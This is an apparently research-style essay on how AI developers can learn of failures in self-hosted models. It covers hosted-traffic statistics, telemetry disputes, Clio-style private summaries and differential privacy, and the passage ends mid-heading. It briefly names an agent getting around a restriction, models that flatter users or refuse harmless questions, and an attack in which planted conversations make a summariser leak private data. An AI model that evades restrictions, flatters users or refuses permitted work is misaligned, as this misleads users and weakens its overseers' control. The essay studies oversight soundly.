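| ChatGPT Enterprise, to March 2026 | A wide range of office work, led by writing, communication and synthesis of information | Personal accounts, other plans and the API |
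| Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat | 82–89% work | Data that Microsoft isolates under its EU Data Boundary; educational institutions; commands given inside a document |
| Claude.ai, November 2025 | 34% computing and mathematics; 15% education | Use through the API |
| Claude API, November 2025 | 46% computing and mathematics; 13% office administration | Customers who reach Claude through another company's cloud |

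Some of the missing groups are those that most resemble self-hosting customers. An organisation whose data falls under the EU Data Boundary, for example, probably has more in common with a sovereign-cloud customer than the average Copilot user does. OpenAI also excludes banned accounts, which removes much of the misuse. The companies may still monitor all these groups for abuse, so the gaps limit outsiders' knowledge more than the companies' own.

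Customers can also split their work between hosted and self-hosted models, and the developer cannot see the self-hosted part. A hospital may use a hosted service for its press releases and keep patient records on its own machines. The developer then sees plenty of traffic from the hospital but none from its medical work. *Missing data as data* points out that we can be more confident that burglary is rare if 99 per cent of residents report none than if 10 per cent do. But the residents who don't respond could be the ones who were burgled. Similarly, a developer could see 99 per cent of all use of its model and still see none of the intelligence analysis done with it.

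Use differs between countries, which complicates the comparison for sovereign clouds. Another paper called *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, found that 18.5 per cent of the conversations in its Indian sample concerned work, compared with 27 per cent worldwide. Use also changes quickly, and OpenAI's picture of its own business customers was out of date within months. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues wrote that ordinary ChatGPT accounted for the overwhelming majority of enterprise use up to March 2026. By June, Codex, OpenAI's agent for longer tasks, was producing 64 per cent of the text that enterprise customers generated with the two products, according to OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026). That figure overstates how many tasks had moved to Codex, because agents write much more per task.

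### When the hidden copy is a different model

Hosted traffic is less useful if the customer's model differs from the hosted one. For Claude Gov, a fine-tuned Gemini or a model that a host has compressed, it can only help the developer decide where to look. If a customer has switched off a safety filter, hosted traffic shows how the model behaves with the filter on.

An air-gapped office may also run a version for a year after hosted customers have moved to its successor. Once the developer retires the old version from its own servers, it gets no new evidence from hosted traffic about the version the office still uses.

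A developer may also have less hosted traffic on the relevant model than its total traffic suggests. In Anthropic's June report, Opus, the company's most capable class of models when the data were collected, handled 54 per cent of Claude Code sessions but only 10 per cent of conversations in the chat products. Anthropic would have to look to that 10 per cent for use comparable to that of a site running Opus for chat.

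### A thousand conversations without a failure

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has one billion hosted conversations and that one in a million resembles a sensitive task, such as deciding which of several children at risk a social worker should visit first. The developer has 1,000 relevant conversations. It checks them all and finds no failures.

Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how high the failure rate could still be after such a clean record. If each task fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* tasks is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 clean conversations, the developer can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3 in 1,000.

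Suppose one self-hosting site runs 200,000 of these tasks. At the upper limit of 3 failures in 1,000, 600 of them would fail. The true number could be zero, but the developer cannot rule out 600 from a hosted record with no failures. To lower the limit to one failure at this site, the developer would need 600,000 relevant conversations without a failure, which would take 600 billion hosted conversations in all.

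The calculation also assumes that the developer would notice every failure. If its monitoring catches only one in ten, the limit rises to 3 in 100, or 6,000 failures at the site. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* describes a drug safety analysis that multiplies the observed cases of a side effect by up to ten to allow for under-reporting. Multiplying doesn't help a developer that has observed no failures, so it has to raise its upper limit instead. One in ten may be optimistic for faults that are hard to notice, such as a missing court order, since people report only a few of the failures they do notice.

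*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, says that readers of a trial that found no harm should ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for it. Searches for harm from AI models are often not very thorough. Anthropic's usage reports, for example, rely on Claude's own assessment of whether a conversation succeeded. If a model missed the court order when it wrote a summary, it may well miss it again when it grades one.

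The 1,000 conversations also have to be independent. If they all came from 20 customers who each used the same instructions and the same kind of file every time, the developer would have closer to 20 trials than 1,000. Even if none of those 20 trials failed, the failure rate could be as high as 14 per cent.

Finding the relevant conversations is difficult too. Suppose the developer's classifier is very accurate and wrongly picks out only one in 10,000 unrelated conversations. From a billion conversations, it would return about 100,000 irrelevant ones along with the 1,000 that matter. If the developer treated them all as relevant, it would think its limit was about a hundred times stricter than it really was. A person could separate the two groups, but would have to read about 101,000 conversations.

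Most published studies search only a sample of a company's traffic. OpenAI's consumer study sampled about 1.1 million conversations, and Anthropic's February sample contained a million. A task that makes up one conversation in a million would appear about once in either sample.

Reweighting is the usual remedy for an unbalanced sample. If legal conversations made up 1 per cent of hosted traffic and half of a ministry's, the developer could count each hosted legal conversation 50 times. To do this, the developer would need to know what the ministry uses the model for, which the ministry may not disclose. Reweighting also works only on examples the developer already has. If the hosted sample contained three conversations about choosing military targets, the whole estimate for that use would depend on those three, and if it contained none, there would be nothing to reweight.

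A large volume of hosted traffic cannot make up for the uses missing from it, as drug trials show. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that researchers can apply the rule of three to subgroups, such as patients of a certain age. The limit for children then depends on the number of children in the trial, so a trial of 10,000 adults provides no limit for children. Doctors may still have good reason to expect a drug to work similarly in children, but that reason has to come from what they know about the drug and about children. A developer likewise needs a reason to expect a hidden task to fail at the same rate as a hosted one.

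### Which failures carry over

Hosted customers will probably run into a failure too if the developer could reproduce it using only publicly available text and its own copy of the weights. They probably won't if the failure also needs something that exists only at a self-hosting customer's site. This test is rough, and the entries in the table are judgements based on it.

| Failure | Example | Would hosted traffic reveal it? |
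|---|---|---|
| General factual error | The model gives the wrong maximum dose of a common drug | Probably, if the error comes from the weights and not from the site's own documents |
| General fault in behaviour | The model flatters users or refuses harmless questions | Probably, unless fine-tuning or local instructions change the behaviour |
| Omission from a long document | A summary leaves out a court order | Sometimes, if hosted customers have similar documents and somebody notices |
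| Unwanted action in long-running work | An agent finds a way around a restriction | The general tendency, perhaps; the particular route depends on local systems |
| Fault tied to classified or specialised data | The model confuses two secret programmes with similar code names | Very unlikely |
| Fault tied to a local tool | An agent misreads the dates in an old case database | Very unlikely, unless hosted customers use the same tool |
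| Fault that does harm because staff are under pressure | An officer with two minutes to decide acts on the first answer | Unlikely; a hosted user would have had time to check the same answer |
| Rare fault with high stakes | The model gives bad advice during an accident at a nuclear plant | Unlikely, because there are so few hosted examples |
| Fault that the customer or host introduced | Fine-tuning weakens the model's safety training | No |

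The long tasks in the middle of the table are the hardest to classify. Anthropic's January report found that Claude succeeded less often on tasks that would take a person longer. A failure rate averaged over all hosted conversations, most of which are short, would therefore be too low for a site that mainly uses the model for long tasks. The developer could limit the comparison to long tasks, but many failures in those tasks involve the files, permissions and software that the agent works with. Similarly, the predictions in Sheahan and Carroll's experiment with public chats were far less accurate for tasks in which a model uses tools.

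Frequent use is also a poor guide to where mistakes matter most. Data analysis accounted for 33.7 per cent of researchers' Claude sessions in a study Anthropic released on 5 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*. But scientists in a survey rated coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results. Anthropic will learn most about the work people bring to Claude most often.

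Some important uses are concentrated in a few days of the year. Conversations about tax were eight times as common on 14 April 2026, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Anthropic saw this because it had begun sampling continuously. Its earlier reports each drew on seven days of traffic, and most weeks would have missed the peak. Tax deadlines come every year, but a developer cannot prepare in the same way for the day when a health ministry suddenly uses its model to ration a scarce drug during an epidemic.

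### Tests at the site and simulations elsewhere

The customer can get much stronger evidence from far fewer examples, because it has the right tasks, the right tools and the right version of the model. If the site in the example above checked a random 3,000 of its 200,000 tasks and found no failures, it could be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate was below 1 in 1,000. The developer's billion hosted conversations gave a limit three times as high. If the true rate were 3 in 1,000, the site would expect to find about nine failures, and could use them to work out what went wrong.

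Such a check is feasible but takes a lot of staff time. If a caseworker needed ten minutes to compare each answer with the file, 3,000 checks would take 500 hours, or about three months of one person's working time. The site would also have to choose the tasks at random, because the rule of three would not apply if managers picked examples that seemed typical or staff checked only the answers that looked odd. The checkers have to be able to recognise a failure, which is hard when the right answer is a matter of judgement.

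Prepared tests take less work, since the customer can reuse the same questions on every new version of the model. The Department of War tests Claude models in roughly this way before approving them. Prepared tests are good at catching the return of a known fault but miss faults that nobody thought to write a question about. It would probably work best to run prepared tests before each installation and randomly check real work afterwards. The customer would benefit from both even if it told the developer nothing.

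A developer can also try to recreate the setting it cannot see on its own computers. It could simulate the social services office, with invented families, long case files and a copy of the casework software, then run the model there thousands of times. It would know where it had hidden each court order, so it could count omissions exactly, which it cannot do with real traffic. It could also stage emergencies that hosted customers almost never face.

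The result depends on how well the developer knows the setting it is imitating. Public conversations are easy to obtain, but they may contain the wrong mix of uses. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) compared Australian conversations in the public WildChat collection with OpenAI's own published usage data. Among work-related conversations, 21 per cent of those from WildChat sought information, compared with 11 per cent in OpenAI's data. Some of the gap may come from differences between countries or periods, but a developer that built its simulation from WildChat alone would probably test too many factual questions and too few requests for practical advice.

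A customer could correct much of this without revealing any files. The social services office could tell the developer that its files run to 300 pages, a third of them are scans, the casework software dates from the 1990s and each caseworker gets through 40 summaries on a Friday. An intelligence service might treat even these details as secret. The developer would then have to guess the setting, and a model that passed the developer's simulation might still fail on the service's real work.

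## Why do self-hosted models not simply report back to the developer?

Much of the business software that organisations run on their own computers sends its maker telemetry, which is data about how people use the software and where it fails. The software that runs an AI model could do the same wherever it has an internet connection. But customers have fought telemetry for years, and the data they have agreed to send would rarely help anyone find a bad answer from the model.

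### What business software sends

GitLab makes software that programming teams use to store and test their code. Customers can use its hosted service or run a "self-managed" copy. According to GitLab's *Usage statistics*, a self-managed copy compiles a weekly report and sends it to GitLab if the customer's firewall allows it. The report mainly contains totals, such as the number of projects, and whether settings are on or off. An administrator can read the exact report.

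Paying customers' copies also usually send licence data every day so that GitLab can check whether a customer has more users than it has paid for, according to GitLab's *Customer Product Usage Information*. Since 2025, self-managed copies have also recorded individual actions, such as starting an automated test. They replace users' names with pseudonyms and send the records almost immediately, in batches of ten, according to GitLab's *Event data*. The records do not include customers' source code.

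Crash data shows where in a program something went wrong. The tools for Go, a programming language whose development Google leads, can report the names and line numbers of the functions that were running when a tool failed. Go's documentation says these reports include nothing the user wrote.

An administrator can usually stop telemetry by clearing a box in the settings, editing a configuration file or blocking the connection at the firewall. GitLab lets free users switch off all of it, but most paying customers can switch off only part.

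The invented examples in the table show what each kind of data might look like if the social services office's model sent it to the developer after leaving a court order out of a summary.

| Data | Example | What the developer would learn about the omission |
|---|---|---|
| Licence and version | 400 users on version 3.1 | Nothing, but it would know that the office needs any later fix |
| Usage counts | 9,000 summaries this month | Nothing |
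| Event records | A user requested the same summary twice | Perhaps that the first one was unsatisfactory |
| Crash data | The function that failed | Nothing, because nothing crashed |
| Content | The case file and the summary | The omission itself, if somebody recognised it |

Counts can also mislead, as users' ratings did when they made the sycophantic version of GPT-4o look like an improvement. Developers needed the content of interactions, or at least detailed records of what an account or an agent did, to learn most of the safety lessons they have published, and this is the data customers guard most closely.

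### GitLab's retreat and return

On 10 October 2019, GitLab announced that its hosted service and its paid self-managed software would load tracking code in users' browsers. GitLab's *Update on free software and telemetry* (2019) said that some of the data might go to Pendo, an outside analytics company. Users could avoid the tracking only by turning on their browser's "Do Not Track" setting.

The Register's *GitLab pulls U-turn on plan to crank up usage telemetry* (2019) describes disagreement among GitLab's staff about the plan. Lukas Eipert, an engineering manager, had objected in July that a related change would mean tracking individuals instead of collecting anonymous totals. Yorick Peterse, a developer, warned that many customers would be unable to use GitLab if it tracked on-premises installations. Paul Machle, the chief financial officer, thought customers should have no choice because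 sharing the data was "a condition of using our product".

GitLab emailed its customers about the change on 23 October and withdrew it the next day, before it took effect. On 29 October the chief executive, Sid Sijbrandij, apologised and promised that GitLab's products would not send usage data to a third-party analytics service. In November the company limited its revised plan to the hosted service, according to GitLab's *Product Usage Tracking* (2019).

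Machle's view has since prevailed for basic counts. An earlier version of GitLab's *Customer Product Usage Information* let paying self-managed customers ask a sales representative or the support team to exempt them from sending what GitLab calls operational data. Under the current terms, most of them cannot opt out unless they have an offline licence, which GitLab sells for sites without an internet connection.

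GitLab also brought back the more detailed tracking in a milder form. In May 2025, it announced that version 18.0 would collect records of individual actions from self-managed customers by default (GitLab, 2025). This time GitLab ran the collection itself, let customers switch it off before it began, and kept logs that the customers' security staff could inspect. According to its *FAQ*, GitLab does not collect these records from air-gapped sites by default.

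Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, runs its own copy of GitLab. Someone there saw the notice while logged in as an administrator and opened a ticket titled *Disable GitLab 18.0 data collection*, with the comment "Seems like something we should disable." The ticket is now marked resolved. One ticket doesn't show how common this response was, but it does show that an organisation can refuse without having a particular complaint about the data or weighing what GitLab might have learned from it.

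### Microsoft and the Dutch government

In 2018, most Dutch government bodies kept their documents in their own data centres, but Microsoft Office was sending parts of those documents to the United States. The Ministry of Justice and Security, which negotiates with Microsoft for about 300,000 government workstations, had hired the consultancy Privacy Company to examine the software. The company's *Impact assessment shows privacy risks Microsoft Office ProPlus Enterprise* reports that Office sent between 23,000 and 25,000 types of event, compared with at most 1,200 for Windows 10, and that 20 to 30 teams of Microsoft engineers used the Office data.

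The data included some of the content officials were working on. If an official looked up a word in the online spelling checker or translation service, Microsoft could collect the sentences before and after it. Privacy Company also said that sensitive or classified information could end up in Microsoft's records, for example through email subject lines. The police and the courts used the same software, so a subject line might have named a suspect. Administrators could not switch the collection off, and they could not read what Office was sending because Microsoft had encoded it.

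Dutch ministers told parliament in July 2019 that the collection had not complied with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Their letter, Tweede Kamer's *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)* (2019), says Microsoft had agreed to an improvement plan on 26 October 2018. By May 2019, Microsoft had published documentation of the data, adapted a viewer to show users what left their computers, and given administrators a choice of three levels: "Required", "Optional" and "Neither". A new contract cut the purposes for which Microsoft could use the data from eight to three and gave the government the right to audit it.

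Privacy Company's *New DPIA on Microsoft Office and Windows software* (2019) describes tests of the new version. At the "Required" and "Neither" levels, the consultants found no text from files, emails or conversations, and little difference between the two levels. Even at "Neither", Microsoft collected data about online features such as translation and about services such as licence checks.

This is good evidence that a customer can make a vendor change its telemetry, though this customer had 300,000 workstations and was backed by a strict privacy law. Microsoft offered the technical changes to business customers worldwide, but the contract terms covered only the Dutch state. The settlement is less encouraging for AI developers because it worked partly by removing content from the telemetry, and content is what they need most. The Dutch authorities have since examined AI too, and in December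 2024 they raised four high risks in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a cloud service, according to de Ranitz in *Microsoft Update*.

### Go asks for volunteers

On 8 February 2023, Russ Cox, who then led Go's development at Google, published a plan for telemetry meant to collect so little data that people would accept having it on by default. Go's tools would keep weekly counts on each user's computer and occasionally send some of them to Google, with no user or machine identifiers. Google would publish everything it received. In *The Design of Transparent Telemetry*, Cox (2023) argued for having it on by default because most people never change their settings, so an opt-in system would mostly collect data from experts.

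Many Go users objected anyway, some because they did not trust Google, according to *Google's Go may add telemetry that's on by default*. On 24 February, Cox made the system opt-in. Several people had told him they would volunteer to turn it on but would turn it off if it were on by default. He also worried that other projects might cite Go to justify collecting far more data.

Cox (2023) hoped that 10 per cent of Go users would opt in to telemetry and said he would be thrilled with 20 (*Opting In to Transparent Telemetry*). He had heard of opt-in rates as low as a few per cent elsewhere. The Go team cannot measure its own rate precisely because it receives no data from users who don't opt in.

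The Go team released the first tool with telemetry in October 2023, and about 100 people turned on uploading. The team then began asking people who used the code editor VS Code for Go whether they wanted to join. By September 2024 it had asked 5 per cent of them, and about 1,800 participants were reporting each week, according to The Go Blog's *Telemetry in Go 1.23 and beyond*. If the other 95 per cent joined at the same rate, the total would reach about 36,000, a little over 1 per cent of the three million installations Cox assumed for his calculations. That is probably an overestimate, because the 1,800 included people the team had reached in other ways.

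A small sample can still give a precise estimate. Cox calculated that about 16,000 reports would be enough to estimate a proportion to within 1 percentage point, with 99 per cent confidence. By the same formula, 1,800 reports give a margin of about 3 points, which is good enough for many decisions.

The bigger problem is that volunteers may not be representative of all users. The first 100 or so participants sent almost no data from Windows computers, so a fault that occurred only on Windows could have gone unnoticed even if it affected every Windows user. The prompt in VS Code then skewed the sample towards people who use VS Code. Cox had foreseen that people who read the team's blog would be more likely to join. He thought that if 10,000 visible systems all worked properly, it was "incredibly unlikely" that a problem affected even 5 per cent of all systems, but he acknowledged that this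 holds only if the visible systems resemble the rest.

Volunteers for AI telemetry would probably be just as unrepresentative. A software company might send reports from its self-hosted model, while an intelligence service almost certainly would not. The developer would get more data about programming, which it already sees plenty of on its own servers, and learn nothing about intelligence work.

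### Why customers refuse, and what it costs

Customers worry first about leaks, and even totals can reveal something about a customer. Cox accepted that if a company were known to be the only user of an obscure configuration, someone might pick its reports out of the published data. A sudden rise in the number of prompts a defence ministry sent at night could suggest that it was planning an operation.

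Customers also have legal duties to the people whose data they hold. Under the GDPR, an organisation needs a lawful reason to pass on personal data, including data about its own staff. Privacy Company pointed out that Microsoft couldn't rely on employees' consent to collect such data, because employees depend on their employer. A vendor that collected data from a hospital would have the same problem with nurses' data, and probably a larger one with data about the patients they write about.

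A telemetry connection also gives security staff another route to guard. An intruder already inside the network could disguise stolen files as routine reports, and the vendor's collection server would hold information about many customers in one place. None of the three disputes involved such an attack, but a bank or ministry has little to gain from opening a route it doesn't need.

Customers also have reason to distrust vendors' motives, because vendors often use the same data to make money. GitLab uses its licence data in discussions about renewals. Before the Dutch settlement, Microsoft's purposes for the data it collected included showing users recommendations and anything else it considered compatible with its stated purposes. Customers asked to send data for safety may well wonder whether it will also be used for sales.

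Vendors reply that they can't fix faults they don't know about. Cox (2023) gives a persuasive example in *Transparent Telemetry for Open-Source Projects*. In early 2020, a change to Go accidentally made Mac users install Xcode, a large package of Apple programming tools, before they could build even some simple programs. Users followed the pop-up instructions to install it, and nobody reported the fault before the Go team found it in late 2022 while investigating something else. Cox says a count of how often Go failed to find its ready-made files would have made the fault obvious.

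Data from Go users who volunteered to share it has since supported his argument. The team had put checks in its code for conditions it thought were almost all impossible, and telemetry showed that many of them occurred in practice. Some of the bugs this revealed were invisible to users, and others caused slightly wrong suggestions that the team thought people would find mildly annoying but probably not report. Similarly, a caseworker may correct a poor summary and move on without reporting it. But the checks caught only problems that a programmer had thought to check for, and nobody can write a check for every fact that a summary might omit.

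The concessions that ended these disputes did not always produce much data. Published lists of fields, a way to view the data, the new contract and the removal of content all helped to satisfy the Dutch government. Making telemetry optional settled the argument over Go but left a small and skewed sample. GitLab offers users of its free self-managed software some paid features if they send usage data. It's unclear how many have accepted.

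A licence that requires connected customers to report avoids most of the bias that comes from relying on volunteers. This requirement has probably been GitLab's most effective way to get basic counts. But GitLab exempts offline customers, and extending the requirement to content would drive away many customers who self-host to keep their content private.

### Why models are harder

Go's telemetry is safe to send largely because its reports contain only words already stored on the collection server, such as the names of Go's own functions. A prompt can't meet that standard, because the user writes it. A caseworker's prompt may include a child's name, address and medical history. Crash data also shows an engineer which line of code to examine, but when a model omits a court order, there is no faulty line to find, so the engineer still needs the case file or something very like it. Unless software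 can summarise prompts safely before anything leaves the site, the customer can't send useful data without revealing too much.

A developer of open-weight models cannot count on receiving even the harmless data. Weights cannot send anything by themselves, so any report has to come from the software that runs them. The customer chooses that software and can pick a program with no reporting code, or delete the code if the program is open source.

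A customer can keep its own detailed record of how a self-hosted model performs. Grayhat Developers, a software company with fewer than 40 staff, runs Gemma, Google's open-weight model, on a machine at its own premises. *Create Your Own Work Stack* (Bazaz, Amjad and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company added its own monitoring to catch errors early. Staff found the first version of the system hard to set up, so the company replaced it and collected 39 comments on the second version, including six about the model's performance and quality. The paper describes no arrangement for sending any of this feedback to Google.

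An air-gapped model can't send reports automatically, but someone can still carry a file out. GitLab lets administrators of offline sites download the weekly report, take it to a connected computer and upload it. According to GitLab's *Service Ping FAQ*, customers who share data manually may remove sensitive parts first. An air-gapped model could produce a similar file of error counts and ratings. But someone at the site would have to get permission and remember to send it each time, and GitLab doesn't require its offline customers to send theirs.

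Some current products require telemetry from customers who run AI on their own premises. The connected version of Gemini, for example, exports usage measurements and cannot run for long without its connection. GitLab requires less. Customers who run its AI features, GitLab Duo, only on models they host themselves can turn off reporting on how people use those features, but those who pay for GitLab and have an ordinary online licence must still send operational counts.

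GitLab's telemetry also goes to GitLab, which may not have trained the model. GitLab says it does not share the Duo data with independent third parties. If a customer runs another company's model inside GitLab with all reporting on, GitLab may learn that programmers have stopped using a feature, but the model's developer will not learn this from the data.

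## Can usage be summarised without the developer reading it?

A customer that won't send its prompts to a developer might agree to send a summary of them. The social services office could report that the model condensed 9,000 case files in a month and omitted something important in 12 of them, without naming any family. Software that writes such summaries exists, but the best-known example works on conversations its developer already holds.

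### How Clio works

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that lets Anthropic study how people use Claude without having staff read the conversations. Anthropic has since renamed it Anthropic Insights. It works in five steps:

1. **Extract.** A small Claude model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user asked for. Its instructions tell it to leave out names and other private details.
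2. **Group.** Another program turns each answer into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. Similar answers get similar numbers, and an algorithm uses these to sort the answers into groups.
3. **Drop small groups.** Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few different accounts.
4. **Describe.** A larger Claude model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group, compares them with answers from neighbouring groups, and writes a title and a two-sentence description.
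5. **Audit.** Claude checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description contains private details.

Claude also arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with "writing" and work down to much narrower topics. If the office ran Clio on its own logs, the analyst would see the size of a group with a name like "Summarise long legal and family files", but would not see any of the files.

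To test Clio, Anthropic generated 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on topics it had chosen. Clio assigned 94 per cent of them to the right one of 20 broad categories, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful topics, its accuracy was 84 per cent. Staff also checked Claude's summaries of 200 real conversations and judged 96 per cent accurate. The main errors came from long conversations about several things, where the summary left out some of the user's requests.

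An automated auditor checked material from 5,000 conversations for privacy at successive stages. It found details that could identify a person or a small group in about 10 per cent of the raw conversations, about 1.5 per cent of the material after the first step, and none of the final descriptions. The auditor was itself a Claude model, though it had scored 98 per cent on a test set of 1,237 examples. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of a run at about $49 per 100,000 conversations, so a customer could afford to summarise its own logs.

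These results are good, but they mostly measure whether Clio identifies the topic correctly. A developer that wants to learn from failures needs to know how well the model did the task, and Clio could correctly label a conversation "summarise a case file" even if the summary left out the court order. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the published accuracy figures do not cover questions about the model's behaviour.

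### What Anthropic found with it

Clio revealed abuse that nobody could have recognised from one conversation. Many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic, though no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Investigators concluded that the accounts belonged to a coordinated spam operation and removed them. They also removed a network that used one elaborate prompt structure for sexual role-play, and several accounts reselling access to Claude.

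Anthropic then compared Clio's ratings with those of its safety classifiers. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They also wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing monsters' combat statistics.

For this safety work, however, Anthropic switched off the minimum group size and the final audit. A few authorised staff could trace results back to accounts and read conversations that Anthropic's systems had flagged. A customer that keeps its model in-house to protect its files is unlikely to accept these terms, so Clio's record on abuse is weak evidence for what a fully private summary would reveal. Even with the protections off, according to Tamkin and colleagues, Clio is no use for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse, and can't prove that a behaviour is absent.

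### Stronger guarantees

Clio's privacy protection depends on models following their instructions. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026, *CLIOPATRA*) used a local copy of Clio to show that an outsider who plants conversations can sometimes make such a system reveal private information. Anthropic considers this attack possible but impractical.

*Urania* (2025) relies on a mathematical guarantee instead of instructions. A model extracts keywords from the conversations, and the system adds random noise when it groups and counts them, so that no individual conversation noticeably affects the result. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026) applied this method to the use of Google's image generator, Nano Banana. The analysts could not view any images or conversations.

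*SHIP* (2026) objects that group descriptions and keyword counts are often too coarse, because they don't show which attributes occur together. An engineer investigating missing court orders would want to know whether most of the omissions came from scanned files, and she couldn't work that out from separate totals for omissions and scans. SHIP offers the same kind of guarantee but produces structured data that engineers can use to answer such questions.

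All these systems start from conversations that a provider has collected, so Clio cannot summarise conversations that Anthropic never receives. Anthropic also excludes some customers with zero-retention agreements from its safety runs.

### When the developer holds nothing

Google has a similar problem with AI models that run on people's phones. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) points out that a developer can know that a model is running without knowing whether it struggles with new slang, or whether people ignore its suggested replies because the replies are socially awkward. Engineers have four techniques for finding this out, and often combine them.

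In **federated analytics**, each phone or site runs the calculation on its own data and sends out only the result. The office would run an agreed program on its logs and send the developer two numbers, 12 omissions and 9,000 summaries. The developer would still see the office's totals, and some customers who object to telemetry consider even totals too revealing.

**Secure aggregation** hides each site's total and shows the receiver only the sum. In a simple version, two sites agree on a secret random number, which one adds to its count and the other subtracts from its own. If the office has 12 omissions, a hospital has 5 and the secret number is 700, the office sends 712 and the hospital sends −695. Neither number alone reveals a site's count, but they add up to 17. With only two sites, each could subtract its own count from the sum and learn the other's, so the method needs at least three.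 Older versions needed devices to stay online for several rounds of messages. Gascón and Raykova's version needs one message from each device, and Google plans to use it to check how well Android's on-device safety classifiers work.

**Differential privacy** adds random noise to a result to limit what the result reveals about whether any one record was in the data. Adding or removing a record can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most *e*^ε, where a smaller privacy parameter ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.11, so someone who sees the result learns almost nothing about whether a particular family's file contributed to it.

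**Protected hardware** lets customers check what a program will do with their data before they hand it over. Encryption keeps the computer's owner out of the program's memory, as in the connected version of Gemini. The processor also issues a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, in a process called attestation. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) describes a design in which a phone uploads its data only after verifying the fingerprint and checking that its settings allow the proposed use.

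*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that comes closest to giving a developer the benefits of Clio without access to the conversations. A phone encrypts its data and attaches a list of the programs that may process it. A key service releases the decryption key only to those programs, and both the service and the programs run on protected hardware. There, a Gemma model sorts uploads into categories one at a time, and the system adds noise to the totals before anyone at Google sees them. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) extends the approach to other programs, and phones still have the full list before they upload anything.

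Google uses the system to analyse how people use the Recorder app on Pixel phones, and the code is public so that outsiders can check Google's claims, according to Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use*. But slides published by USENIX, a computing association, show that the production version runs a small model with about 4 billion weights, and that speed and memory make models above 20 billion weights a significant challenge. The small model might sort recordings by topic quite well and still fail to detect that a summary of a 300-page file omits a court order.

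The hardware guarantee has gaps too. Cheu and colleagues assume that the chip maker and the operator do not conspire, and concede that the system does not yet prevent leaks through side channels, such as the timing of a program or the length of encrypted data. Gascón and Raykova expect researchers to keep finding new leaks of this kind, so they add secure aggregation as a second layer.

The greater difficulty for a self-hosting customer is that the files leave its premises, even if encrypted. The table compares what each technique requires.

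| Technique | What the developer receives | Connection | Program that someone has to trust | Number of sites or records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated analytics | Each site's totals | Needed to send totals, unless someone carries them out | The one that reads the logs at each site | One site is enough |
| Secure aggregation | The sum across sites | Needed at every site | The one that masks each site's count | Several sites that do not collude |
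| Differential privacy | Totals with noise | None of its own | The one that adds the noise | Enough records to stand out from the noise |
| Protected hardware | Whatever the approved program releases | Needed for uploads and usually for checking the fingerprint | The approved program and the processor's own software | One site is enough |

### What disappears

Noise that protects one person's record can also hide a serious incident. To protect a count, engineers commonly add a random number from the Laplace distribution, which is centred on zero. If each record changes the count by at most one, the scale of the noise is 1/ε and its standard deviation is √2/ε. At ε = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 14, and the noise is within 30 of zero 95 per cent of the time.

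Suppose self-hosting customers had 3,000 minor faults and 3 severe ones. The published count would usually fall between 2,970 and 3,030 for minor faults, which is accurate enough for practical purposes, but between −27 and 33 for severe ones. A developer could conclude very little from a published count of 3 or more severe faults, because noise alone would produce one 37 per cent of the time if there had been none.

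A weaker privacy guarantee would help with faults the developer listed in advance. At ε = 1 the standard deviation is only 1.4, so a count of 3 begins to stand out. But a category nobody listed could expose someone just by appearing in the results, so the system has to withhold it until its noisy count passes a threshold. At ε = 1, that threshold must be about 14 to keep the chance of releasing a category with one record to at most one in a million, so a new kind of fault with 3 records would almost never appear.

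Google uses this effect deliberately in its Gboard keyboard. Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* describes how Gboard finds words that many people type but its dictionary lacks. Words that hardly anyone types stay hidden, which suits a keyboard because a rare word might be somebody's surname. But the same effect would hide the first sign of a dangerous fault from a developer looking for it.

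Google's system currently protects each upload separately, but a customer such as a ministry would probably want to hide its whole contribution. If each site could contribute up to 100 records, hiding a site at ε = 0.1 would take 100 times as much noise, with a standard deviation of about 1,400. That much noise might be tolerable with millions of phones, but a developer with 20 self-hosting customers would learn almost nothing.

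Minimum group sizes cause a similar loss even when no noise is added. Suppose 20 sites each run a program like Clio that drops any group with fewer than 25 users, and a fault has affected 3 users at each site. Every site drops the group, so the developer receives no report of the fault. If the sites had pooled their data first, the group would have contained 60 users and been kept.

Secure aggregation could pool the sites' counts. The developer would see the total of 60 and apply the minimum afterwards. If the system added noise with a standard deviation of 14 once, to the sum, the total would still be clear. If each site added its own noise instead, the combined standard deviation would be about 63, which would hide the fault again.

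Pooling also requires every site to count the same thing. One site's program might label a problem "incomplete summaries" and another's might label it "missing legal information", so the two counts would not be added together. The sites can agree on a list of categories, but then they can't count faults that nobody has thought of, which are the kind Anthropic built Clio to find. Because secure aggregation hides which sites contributed, the developer could warn all 20 sites but would not know which to ask for details.

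Better engineering can recover the 60 users, but it can't recover a single disaster, because differential privacy ensures that no one record visibly changes the result. If a model's advice kills one patient at one hospital, that death is one record. These methods therefore hide the rare, severe events that a developer most needs to hear about, so someone has to report them deliberately.

### A reviewed report from a closed network

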